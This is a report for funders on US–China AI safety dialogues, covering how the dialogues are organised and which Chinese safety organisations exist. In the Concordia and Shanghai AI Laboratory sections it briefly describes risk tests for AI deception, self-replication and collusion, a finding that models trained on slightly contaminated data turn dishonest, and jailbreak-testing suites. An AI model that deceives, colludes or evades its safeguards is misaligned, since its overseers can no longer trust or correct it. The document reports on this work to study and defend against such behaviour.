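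Spies can target participants even when a dialogue's agenda is careful. Guest and Williams left espionage out of their analysis, but one person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from Chinese intelligence. Ruhl sees an advantage in this, because a reassuring message may reach Beijing faster through an intelligence report. But collectors might also pick up information the Americans did not intend to share. The danger also depends on who attends, since a scientist from a leading AI company may know many more technical secrets than a retired diplomat. The security services have the best evidence of how much has leaked, and they are unlikely to publish it.

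The last objection is that the money would do more in Washington. An American funder knows American politics better, and a change in US law would bind some of the world's leading AI companies. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator that was then Good Ventures' partner in the Open Philanthropy Project, gave the first reason when it explained that their policy work had focused on the United States because US policy was "easier for us to understand". They also believed American policy work offered strong opportunities for impact.

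The explanation came in a notice of a $100,000 grant to Carnegie for work on India and China, which Good Ventures made to start learning. Good Ventures gave the same reasons in its own notice of the June 2015 Brookings grant. It described the limits of its own knowledge and did not say that work on China was unimportant. A funder with Chinese-speaking staff and good contacts would have less reason to follow its example.

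Founders Pledge replies that dialogues are cheap. In its experience, a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, mainly for the venue and for briefings before and after. It says this compares favourably with the research projects, roundtables and op-eds that advocates use to reach the same kind of people, and a dialogue can reach two governments at once. But this compares costs without results, and a $200,000 meeting that changes nothing is worse value than a $1 million campaign that changes a law. Better evidence could in principle settle the question, but someone would have to estimate the effects of both kinds of spending. A more persuasive reply is that American law cannot make Chinese models safe, so a funder who spends everything in Washington does nothing about that part of the risk.

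### The caution of 2018

Well before most of these grants, effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of doing good, were worrying about how to approach China. In 2018 Benjamin Todd and Brian Tse wrote a guide for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The version now online, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, recommends training specialists on China and advises against broad outreach there.

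Todd and Tse's main reason was what they called "lock in", meaning that a message circulates for years and first impressions are hard to change. 80,000 Hours had experienced this outside China, where many people still thought it mainly advised them to earn a lot and give it away, although it had said many times that this was usually not the best option. Mistakes in China could do more harm, because the government is wary of independent groups that seek grassroots change, and a blacklisting is nearly irreversible. There were already translation problems, as the first Chinese name for effective altruism suggested great self-sacrifice and sounded like a foreign political ideology, and one possible term for "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game.

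The guide proposed making a few strong connections with Chinese experts instead, and having at least ten people in the movement who had spent three years or more studying the subject or living in China. It described the need as a good understanding of China "rather than funding". A donor following the guide in 2018 would have funded language courses and fellowships before conferences.

80,000 Hours' current guide, *China-related AI safety and governance*, is much more open to working inside Chinese institutions. It suggests safety research at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba or at university laboratories, and policy research at Chinese think tanks, whose government ties give them a more direct route to policymakers. The 2018 guide identified no Chinese organisation working explicitly on long-term AI safety, but the current one names several laboratories, so a newcomer can join work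 that Chinese researchers are already doing.

80,000 Hours is still cautious. It lists the newer path only as "sometimes recommended" and warns that someone who joins a Chinese AI company may simply speed up the technology. Time in China, or at a company under US trade restrictions, could also make it harder to get an American security clearance. It tells people to avoid acting alone, even when they feel sure they are right, because one person's mistake can damage the whole field. It expects the typical person on this path to have little impact and bases its recommendation on a small chance of a very large impact, and much the same reasoning could apply to a grant for a dialogue.

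### A worked choice

A funder with $450,000 could spend it on a year of dialogue, two years of research or a group in China. Good Ventures gave Carnegie about that much in 2025 for two years of research.

Most published dialogue grants are smaller than that. Packard gave SAIF $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Founders Pledge made or advised on grants of $100,000 for the Brookings AI dialogue and €115,000 for a US–China session on AI and biological risks. Those two grants add about $225,000 to the roughly $2.4 million in other published dialogue grants. At Founders Pledge's prices, $450,000 would pay for between one and four sessions. It would not quite pay for one SAIF meeting at the average of about $530,000, which includes staff and other work.

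A new funder would therefore do better to join an existing series than to start one. Joining also makes the series less dependent on its main donors, and Ruhl thinks a coalition of funders arouses less suspicion of foreign influence. Dialogue is the best choice if the organiser can say which officials will hear the results and the governments are about to discuss the subject. In late 2026, one such subject is testing models for dangerous abilities. The funder should also expect to pay for more than one year, because participants spend early meetings mostly exchanging information and may only start solving problems later.

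Research is a better choice than dialogue for a funder that cannot yet tell which Chinese institutions matter, or whose preferred dialogue organiser has no clear way to reach officials. It can continue when politics makes travel impossible, and outsiders can read and check the results. It carries little risk of leaking secrets and gives Beijing no platform, although critics say some of it has worsened the US–China rivalry. It also does not give anyone in Washington a contact to call in Beijing.

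The cost of supporting a group in China is the hardest to estimate, because there is no published Western grant to a mainland organisation to use as a model. The Future of Life Institute's $252,000 grant to the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests what general support for a small organisation might cost, but costs in Oxford are a poor guide to costs in Beijing. Such a grant makes sense if Chinese laboratories and regulators already respect the group, if there is a lawful way to pay it, and if the funder has someone who can read its work in Chinese. Unlike a visiting delegation, a local group can talk to Chinese developers all year. But foreign money may make the authorities suspicious of the group, which would then suffer far more than the donor.

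For a funder with no China expertise, research looks like the best thing to fund first, because it would help the funder choose either of the other options later. A funder that already knows and trusts an organiser has good reason to choose dialogue. Some grants combine the two. In December 2024 Founders Pledge began working with Carnegie on a project to inform policy on US–China AI competition and host Track II dialogues on extreme risks, and coordinated $300,000 from several donors to fund it. A grant of that size would leave our funder $150,000, enough to match Packard's second grant to SAIF.

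## Organising a dialogue, from invitations to a signed text

Organisers have to decide early what a dialogue should produce, because most of their other choices follow from that. IDAIS aims to produce a public statement, so it needs famous scientists, a text they can all accept and some publicity. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security brings together former officials and security experts, who meet quietly to find out what each country means and intends. They can have a useful round without publishing anything.

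Most of the public advice on running AI dialogues comes from the guide that IAPS published in October 2023. It is dated 31 October, which is also the date IDAIS gives for its first meeting. Fynn Heide, who later co-founded SAIF, wrote it with two co-authors. The guide draws heavily on the history of Pugwash and on handbooks for Track II talks about violent conflicts, and all three writers admitted to having little experience of AI dialogues. Their advice is sensible, but much of it was untested on AI when they wrote it.

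### Choosing conveners

Invitations go out in the convener's name, so people on both sides have to trust the convener. IDAIS relied on four scientists as conveners, two from each side, so a scientist in Beijing or California could hear about the meeting from a senior colleague. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua.

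Heide and Conor McGurk worked with FAR.AI to develop the first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Before joining GovAI, Heide had researched Chinese data and technology policy at a think tank and two consultancies, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Fynn Heide*.

Both organisations meant SAIF's time inside FAR.AI to be temporary, and *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* explains that they began to separate once SAIF had its own US charity status. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined SAIF's board in a personal capacity. Starting inside an existing organisation seems a good route for a new dialogue, because the organisers can hold a meeting or two before they have to set up a charity. SAIF says it now also does research, runs workshops and advises other nonprofits.

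SAIF has worked with different partners over time. The details below of the first four meetings come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and those of the fifth come from *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a news item from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR.

| Meeting | Date | Place | Partners named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 31 October 2023 | Ditchley Park | None |
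| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | None |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Berggruen Institute |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

Yao, one of the conveners, is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which was one of the hosts in Shanghai. A local host can presumably arrange meetings with officials and companies that a small American nonprofit could not arrange alone.

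Brookings and Tsinghua organised their dialogue jointly. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a public discussion with members of the dialogue, Xiao Qian described how it began. After a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister, apparently Fu Ying, about talks between the two countries, and the first round took place that October. When two institutions run a dialogue together, each can vouch for its own people and knows whom to brief at home, but either can end the series.

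Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, supported limiting it to two countries because, in Meserole's view, nuclear norms had begun between the superpowers and then spread to everyone else. Meserole hoped that norms for military AI would do the same.

A private mediator can also convene a dialogue. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice during 2023. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, convened the meetings. Companies may find this arrangement easier to accept because nobody expects them to sign anything or appear in a group photograph.

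Participants will ask who is paying, whoever convenes the dialogue. IAPS recommends funders without strong ties to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish view of the other country. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because Americans thought Cyrus Eaton, its early patron, was biased towards communism. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo and a patron of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, opened its 2025 discussion by promoting the slogan "no harm to citizens" for military AI. Brookings stated its independence just before he spoke, and a convener can do little more once it has given its patron a place on stage.

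### Choosing participants

IAPS suggests inviting people who follow the meeting's rules, are willing to look beyond official positions and are well connected to the groups the organisers hope to influence. These qualities can conflict, because someone well connected to a ministry may be the least free to depart from its position, particularly on the Chinese side.

IDAIS combines computer scientists with a smaller number of governance experts and former officials. Its first statement had 19 signatories, and the Shanghai statement of 2025 had 32. Fu Ying signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, as did Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who works on AI governance. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams include more people who specialise in military affairs than IDAIS does. Colin Kahl, who led the American team in 2025, had run policy at the Defense Department under President Biden.

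Organisers also have to decide how many people to bring back. Returning participants already know the rules and have had time to build friendships, while new ones bring new contacts. Brookings has kept its teams fairly steady, but Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher, joined in September 2023 through a working group on terminology. A small task like this lets both teams get to know a newcomer before the main meeting.

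Inviting other countries can make a dialogue feel less like a contest between two powers, and may protect participants from accusations at home that they are dealing with a rival. But IAPS found that, besides the United States and China, every country in the top ten for AI research publications except India was a clear American ally. Inviting a few more leading experts could therefore leave the Chinese participants outnumbered. IDAIS has invited people from Canada, Britain and Singapore, among others, and accepts that risk in return for more expertise.

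The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations had the opposite imbalance at its 2025 dialogue in Beijing. According to its *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), the Chinese delegation had 16 members and the American one had 8. The Chinese side included people from the chip industry and several universities, and the American side had consultants, investors and an insurance executive.

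Organisers can publish all, some or none of the participants' names, though both governments will probably know who attended anyway. Publicity gives a meeting credibility, but it can keep a participant from being invited elsewhere. IAPS notes that President Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. IAPS suggests naming only the people who gain from publicity and saying openly that the list is incomplete.

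### Picking a venue

The usual advice is to meet somewhere neutral that participants can reach without visa trouble, with places to eat and walk together. IAPS mentions Singapore and Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both the US and China. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue meets in third countries and moved online during the pandemic. Some rounds have been in Munich, and Germany is an American ally, so "neutral" in this case mostly means that neither side is the host.

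Brookings timed its February 2025 round to coincide with the Munich Security Conference. IDAIS likewise ended its Shanghai meeting the day before the World AI Conference opened there. Such timing makes it easier to attract busy people who are coming to the city anyway and gives them a less conspicuous reason to travel.

IDAIS has met twice in China rather than on neutral ground, and never in the United States. Meeting in China gave the scientists access to officials and executives whom they could not easily have brought to Ditchley Park. In Beijing they could present their proposals to senior officials and chief executives on the second day, and in Shanghai they again met officials and company executives.

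### Choosing topics

A good topic is one that both sides care about and can discuss without giving away secrets. Guest and Williams, who list possible topics, consider one fairly safe if people can discuss it without using non-public information about the technical details or capabilities of AI systems. Their list includes company practices, national regulation, international institutions, ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, and methods for testing models.

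The test is harder to apply than it looks, because people can give information away indirectly. If a participant mentions that a company has started testing its models for a particular dangerous ability, the others may infer that the company's newest model has that ability or soon will. Even a strong interest in biological weapons could suggest that someone has seen a worrying result.

Guest and Williams also distinguish between topics that sound alike. Participants can safely compare rules on when researchers should withhold a dangerous paper, since knowing the rules doesn't help anyone get round them, but details of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief. Among technical subjects, they favour research on how AI systems behave when they interact and on stopping systems from seeking power, because neither is likely to make an individual model much more capable. They leave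 out American export controls on China because they are unsure whether discussing them would be productive. The National Committee's dialogue does cover those controls, but it is about trade and the digital economy as a whole.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for topics that both sides already care about by comparing 44 documents in their original languages, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. The documents are government policies and company papers collected in April 2024, most of them from 2023 or later. Researchers went through each one line by line and marked 430 quotations about particular risks or ways of governing AI, using categories adapted from a CSET database. Two authors then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled differences between their judgements by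 discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting many groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
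| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The paper discussed only the strong and moderate subjects in detail, because those looked most promising for talks. Even on these subjects, the two countries can use similar words for different concerns. For example, both want companies to evaluate models. The American documents focused on whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon. A leading Chinese benchmark covered hazardous chemicals, but listed them as forbidden content alongside gambling and pornography. An organiser who put "model evaluation" on the agenda without explaining this difference could lose most of a day.

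Siddiqui and colleagues then matched topics to different kinds of meeting. They suggested that governments discuss tests relevant to national security and the problem of terrorists or criminals stealing model weights, that standards bodies discuss reliability, and that companies discuss how to label AI-generated content. For Track II talks they proposed newer ideas, such as registering models or setting thresholds for the computing power used to train them. They thought the scientists at IDAIS could discuss how AI might help make AI safer. Siddiqui works at SAIF, so the study also served as planning for his own organisation.

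Its evidence has aged quickly, because the American half relies heavily on an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump has since rescinded. The authors left out international declarations, think-tank reports, court decisions and almost all local policies to focus on what each country tells its own people at national level. They did not calculate how consistently different researchers applied the categories. They also concede that dialogue may not be most valuable where the two countries already agree. For example, the countries agree on reliability but may learn more by discussing liability, on which they do not agree.

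Organisers disagree about whether to discuss military topics. IAPS recommends that scientists' dialogues mostly avoid them, since talk of national security tends to make people think about winning. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua is almost entirely about them. Both choices make sense given the participants, because computer scientists have little influence over how an army chooses its targets, while a former defence official may know whom to contact about it.

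### Getting people to talk

Most dialogues use some version of the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. People can then try out an idea without having to defend it later, and a good proposal doesn't become suspect because of who made it. But outsiders cannot hold anyone to what they said. The organiser of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering invited journalists so that the results would not look like the work of a secretive group. IAPS still prefers confidentiality for unofficial AI talks.

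The rule does not stop people from reading out official positions, and a group can easily spend a whole meeting agreeing on principles. An expert meeting in Thailand in May 2024 belonged to a series that used role-playing exercises to avoid this. A former senior US official described one exercise in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. A weapon from one imaginary country, Green-Land or Blue-Land, hits a plane and kills a pilot from the other. The country whose weapon it was insists that it never intended the attack and that an algorithm went wrong.

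Participants soon saw that nobody would believe this. A country could make its case only if it had tested the weapon properly beforehand and could show how it had done so. They then discussed who should investigate such an accident, since neither country would let the other lead an inquiry into its forces. The Americans wanted shared standards for investigations, including a promise not to use the weapon again until someone had fixed the fault. The former official called the exercise an eye-opener for the Chinese, but no Chinese participant has given a public account of it.

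DefenseScoop did not name the organisers, so the Thailand meeting may have been unrelated to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. That dialogue may well use similar exercises, since Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, was on its 2025 panel. Its members have said more publicly about their topics than about any exercises. The topics include how to identify targets, what data to train military systems on and how to comply with the laws of war.

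Facilitators can help when a discussion gets stuck. IAPS recounts an example from Peter Jones, an experienced organiser of Track II talks. Two groups each believed that their own country's politics was messy and the other's was orderly, so each waited for the other to move first. Jones broke the deadlock by pointing out that they were both making the same assumption. Smaller groups can also help. Jones suggests that in talks between India and Pakistan, submariners from the two navies may understand each other better than the full delegations do.

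### Interpreting and defining terms

Many Chinese AI experts speak good English, but holding a dialogue without interpreters would exclude some of the best people and give native English speakers an advantage. Interpreters do slow the conversation down, and those who don't know machine learning may get technical terms wrong. IAPS recommends finding interpreters who know the subject and preparing a glossary.

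Good interpreting does not prevent confusion when the two sides use the same word to mean different things. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who joined the series that met in Thailand, found that Americans might say "system" where the Chinese said something that translates as "platform". The two sides also defined lethal autonomous weapons differently and misunderstood each other until they wrote their definitions down.

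Brookings and Tsinghua had the same trouble and made a glossary. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including autonomous weapons systems, lethality and human-machine interaction. Hass and Kahl explain that the teams compared the definitions their governments' agencies had published, rather than trying to agree on one for each term. This made sense because private experts have no authority to redefine a military term, and a compromise wording might have hidden the difference they needed to understand. Dong told China Daily that the work was also about "understanding why we define things differently".

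The teams published the glossary in August 2024 and then turned to AI risks. At the twelfth round, in February 2025, they exchanged 20 terms and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The work is slow, and Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that the dialogue had reached 14 rounds by June 2026.

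### Drafting, signing and publishing

IDAIS produces its text during the meeting. In Beijing, the scientists discussed AI risks on the first day, agreed on a statement and presented it to officials on the second. In Venice, the first day's discussions also became the basis of a statement, and policymakers, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson, joined on the second day. More than twenty people would struggle to write such a text from nothing in a day, so the organisers probably prepare a draft. IAPS warns that participants need to feel they are creating the result together, so any draft has to leave room for changes.

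A famous name helps most on the signed text. IDAIS lists signatories with their jobs, so readers can see that the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed the Beijing statement on red lines, and they might wrongly conclude that ByteDance had promised something. Organisers should tell the public and the other participants whether people are signing for themselves or for their employers. Otherwise, participants may feel cheated if the company later acts against the statement.

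Other dialogues publish without collecting signatures. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations holds its talks off the record and then publishes a consensus agreement with the delegates' names at the end. Readers learn what the group recommended but not who argued for what. Members of the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have written a joint collection on military AI, to which Sisson contributed *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Signed articles let people go further than the whole group would, because nobody else has to agree with them.

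A statement in two languages also needs a check that the versions match before anyone signs. The London statement of 2026 was about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Tsinghua AIR published the English original with an official Chinese translation. The English text ends with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", but the Chinese text has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

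The two versions also define "non-state actors" differently. The English version defines them as non-governmental people or groups with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese version defines them as actors without government authorisation, which would seem to leave out a private hacker working on a government's orders. Neither slip changes the main recommendations, but both could embarrass the signatories, and a second translator could have caught them by translating the Chinese back into English.

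Organisers usually want to publish quickly, while the meeting is still news. The first IDAIS statement came out just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, and CHAI's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, quoted all four conveners. But Tsinghua AIR's item on the London meeting appeared more than five weeks after it, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) followed a week later.

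### Following up

Before the meeting, organisers should plan how its results will reach officials. The Americans who went to Thailand met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging-technology offices beforehand and arranged to see them again afterwards. Officials can then say which questions they want answered, and participants have a reason to bring back more than general impressions. The former official hoped the Chinese side did the same but didn't claim to know.

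IDAIS does some of this during the meeting by bringing in officials before participants leave. SAIF also keeps in touch between meetings. In March 2026, a month before London, Heide led a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua to discuss AI safety. Such visits are cheap compared with a conference, and they give organisers a chance to learn which wording will cause problems.

### Signs that a dialogue is failing

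One sign is the same guest list every time. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21, including several of the organisers, had signed at least one earlier IDAIS statement, though the 11 new signatories included two people from a Chinese government think tank and a co-founder of StepFun, a Chinese AI company. Participants also overlap between dialogues. Xiao Qian takes part in both the Brookings–Tsinghua talks and the National Committee's, so a funder who supports both is paying partly for access to the same person. Repetition is worth funding if the regulars trust each other enough to say new things; otherwise, the organiser should replace some of them.

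Speeches are another bad sign. A funder who cannot attend can ask the organiser afterwards for one thing each side learned about the other, without naming anyone. One dull meeting does not prove much. Hass said in the Brookings podcast that after seven years he had found progress "very jagged", with rounds that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden advances. But people who enjoy a dialogue can use this to excuse any number of dull meetings, so a funder should agree with the organiser in advance how many to accept.

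Vague statements are easier to spot because anyone can read them. The National Committee's 2025 agreement calls for both countries to "redouble efforts to find common ground" on AI safety and security, which a government could claim to be doing already. It also recommends that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres, which is specific enough for a government to accept or refuse. Some vagueness is necessary to get everyone to agree, but a text with only vague statements gives officials nothing to act on.

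The laboratories that build the most advanced models may also be missing from a dialogue. An Anthropic researcher signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and senior people from the Chinese company Zhipu signed in Beijing and Venice, but nobody on the first four IDAIS lists gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba or DeepSeek as their employer. At the National Committee's 2025 round, neither side's list included a leading AI laboratory. The delegates to that round recommended bringing in AI companies and holding a separate dialogue on loss of control between leading laboratories and safety experts.

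Staff at AI companies know what their models can do and could change how their employers test those models, but company lawyers may not let them sign anything. The Geneva meetings of 2023 suggest that some companies will come if the talks are private. An organiser who wants companies to take part and also wants a public statement may therefore need two meetings, a closed one for company staff and another for the scientists who will sign.

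## Working inside China: safety organisations and Chinese restrictions

A foreign funder who wants safety work to continue in China between conferences has few organisations to support, and Chinese law makes it hard to pay any of them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes podcast host Nathan Labenz's two weeks there in July 2026. Labenz found no equivalent of the American nonprofits where a few people with one rich patron can work on an unpopular idea for a decade. University researchers with ordinary academic careers do most of the safety work. Concordia AI, the Beijing group that Brian Tse runs, is the best-known organisation outside the universities.

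### Concordia AI

Tse founded Concordia in the early 2020s. It still called itself Concordia Consulting in October 2023, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. It now has offices in Beijing and Singapore, according to GovAI's profile of Tse.

Concordia's staff biographies call it a social enterprise. The Bush China Foundation, an American nonprofit, calls it a startup, and Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) calls it independent. These descriptions don't establish its legal form. Chinese national law has no separate category for social enterprises, so both companies and registered nonprofits use the term. The name "Concordia Consulting" sounds like a company's, but that is weak evidence. A funder could ask for the registration certificate, since companies and nonprofits register with different authorities. Concordia's legal form would affect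 what a foreign foundation could lawfully pay it to do.

Several of its staff have worked with both Chinese and Western institutions. Kwan Yee Ng, who has managed its work with the United Nations, the global AI summits and Track II dialogues, earlier worked with Wang Jisi, a prominent scholar of international relations at Peking University, according to AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Ng has also written for the International AI Safety Report. Another staff member studied at Tsinghua and then researched Chinese technology rules for the US-China Business Council in Beijing, according to DigiChina's *Jason Zhou*. Staff with this experience are useful to foreign visitors because they can explain each side to the other.

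Concordia's funders are not public. No published accounts, donor list or grant shows how large its income is, whether it comes from customers, donors or both, or whether any of it is foreign or Chinese government money. The Bush China Foundation says Tse has advised leading AI companies and think tanks, but doesn't say whether they paid for the advice. A prospective funder can ask to see the accounts in confidence before making a grant.

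More is known about Concordia's links with Chinese official bodies. According to GovAI, Tse advises the World AI Conference on governance, sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, and is an AI expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology. The government backs the conference, several ministries guided the alliance's creation, and the association is the Communist Party's official organisation for scientists. These posts give Concordia a hearing that a foreign group would not get, which it could lose if it offends the government. But advisory posts are common among Chinese experts, and they don't show that the state owns, pays or directs Concordia.

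### Reports and a newsletter

Concordia's first report on the state of AI safety in China ran to about 160 pages and covered domestic regulation, diplomacy and technical research. Its stated purpose was to remedy foreigners' limited knowledge of what China was doing. A year later there was more to report. In 2024 Concordia found that several influential industry associations had set up safety projects or committees, but these mostly dealt with content and data security and paid little attention to the dangers of the most advanced models.

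The 2026 edition, by Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Ng and Tse, covers the year to June 2026. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, as EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports. In 2023 there were only a couple a month. Concordia identified 28 main research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. The growth is too large to dismiss, though paper counts do not measure quality and a loose definition of "safety" could inflate them.

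Its English newsletter is more useful for following current events. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI published four regular briefs, mostly by Wagner and Lindblad, and a long article on the risks of publishing model weights. The briefs covered the Chinese regulator's warnings about loss of control and biological risks, a new safety department at ByteDance, and draft AI laws written by Chinese experts. An American funder with no Chinese-speaking staff could learn a lot from them for free.

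Concordia also argues for a position. Tse's *Op-Ed*, first published in Time magazine, disputes the American claim that safety rules are pointless because China does not care about safety. Tse may well be right, but Concordia wants to persuade Americans to take Chinese safety work seriously as well as describe it. It also needs good relations with the companies and officials it writes about. A funder should therefore compare its reports with work by people who do not depend on access to those companies and officials.

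### The framework written with Shanghai AI Laboratory

In 2025 Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed research institute, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets out which dangers developers should test for and how they should respond to the results. The laboratory's tests based on the framework cover seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI research outside human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

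The framework sets two limits in each area. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an unacceptable level of danger. A developer may release a model below the yellow line normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, it should add stronger protections and restrict the release. Above the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both. In its first round of tests in 2025, the laboratory found that all the models it examined were below the red lines, though some had crossed yellow ones.

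The framework follows an idea that Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, set out in 2024. Zhou said that progress should follow a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability, so that a model becomes safer as fast as it becomes more powerful. This picture is helpful, but the angle depends on how one measures each quantity, and safety has no natural unit.

AI45Lab, the laboratory's safety group, has since released version 1.5, which adds 17 complex scenarios to the tests of hacking ability. The researchers also found that models began to behave dishonestly on unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of their training data was contaminated. A small amount of bad data could therefore undo some of the original developer's safety work when someone adapts a published model.

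The framework's weakness is that companies don't have to follow it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, some Chinese companies promised to publish their own frameworks for severe risks, but Labenz reports that they never did. His best guess is that companies and officials see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping. If he is right, a framework from a state-backed laboratory may have more influence in China than a foreign campaign urging companies to make promises. Such a framework could also let companies leave the matter to someone else.

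### The risk monitoring platform

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform runs the same tests on models from different companies, instead of relying on what the companies say about themselves. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the first version in 2025 tracked models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

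Concordia gives each model two scores in each area. The capability score measures how well the model does tasks that could be dangerous, such as finding weaknesses in software. The safety score measures how well it behaves, for example by refusing harmful requests. Concordia combines the two into a risk index, which rises with the capability score and falls with the safety score. A very capable model can therefore have a lower index than a weaker one with poor safeguards.

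In the first version of Concordia's platform, the risk indices had risen by 17% to 50% over a year, depending on the area. A report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Labenz, who was in China in July, said the platform compared 47 models in five areas, the fifth being manipulation.

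A severalfold rise is much larger than the earlier increases. It is plausible because models became far more capable in 2026, especially at hacking. But new tests or a new formula can also raise an index. If either changed, the comparison is fair only if Concordia scored the older models again by the new method. The index is also not a probability, so a model whose index has doubled is not necessarily twice as likely to cause a disaster.

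The platform's ranking of companies is easier to check. In that ranking, models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the strongest safeguards, and the Chinese models and the other American ones differ less from each other. Anthropic sponsors Labenz's podcast, which is a reason for caution about his account. But FAR.AI's separate tests of how easily users can trick models into breaking their rules gave a similar order, with the Chinese models the easiest to trick.

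Concordia publishes these results in Chinese as well as English, apparently without trouble. Since the results do not flatter Chinese companies, this is some evidence of independence. It is weaker evidence that Concordia could criticise the government, because Chinese regulators also want companies to improve their safeguards, so a company's poor score may not embarrass them.

### Bodies that grew from Chinese institutions

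The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance opened in 2024 with support from the city government. It opened under Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research body, who has also served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. The institute began with Zeng, already an established scientist in China, and his research group, whereas Concordia began with people who knew the Western safety movement and looked for a place in China.

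It does its own technical work. In 2025 its researchers released PandaGuard, a system for testing whether users can trick models into giving forbidden answers. They tested 19 attack methods and 12 defences on 49 models and found that no single defence was best in every respect. Results also varied with how they judged whether an answer was harmful. Foreign laboratories can use or criticise this work without a grant or agreement.

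The institute probably needs a foreign donor less than Concordia might, because city support and academic posts give it a base in China. It may also be less free to choose one. A donor could offer it contact with foreign researchers who work on the same tests. Concordia is the easier partner for explaining Chinese policy to foreigners or making introductions, while the institute is a better partner for technical research.

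Other Chinese institutions are moving in the same direction. Tsinghua University's College of AI launched a safety hub in July 2026. Labenz heard speakers name shared research centres in Berkeley and London as models. The speakers wanted to send students abroad and bring foreign researchers to Beijing. CnAISDA, too, consists of existing Chinese institutions.

Researchers outside such institutions struggle to find money. Nick Corvino, whose ChinaTalk essay EconoTimes summarised, said that independent safety researchers had "basically no money". Charities and similar bodies in China received an estimated 151 billion yuan (about $21 billion) in money and goods in 2023, including 14.6 billion yuan for scientific research. But companies gave more than three-quarters of the total, and the figures do not show how much went to AI safety. A Chinese technology company might improve its reputation by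 funding a university laboratory, but it has less reason to fund a group that may criticise its models.

### What the Overseas NGO law requires

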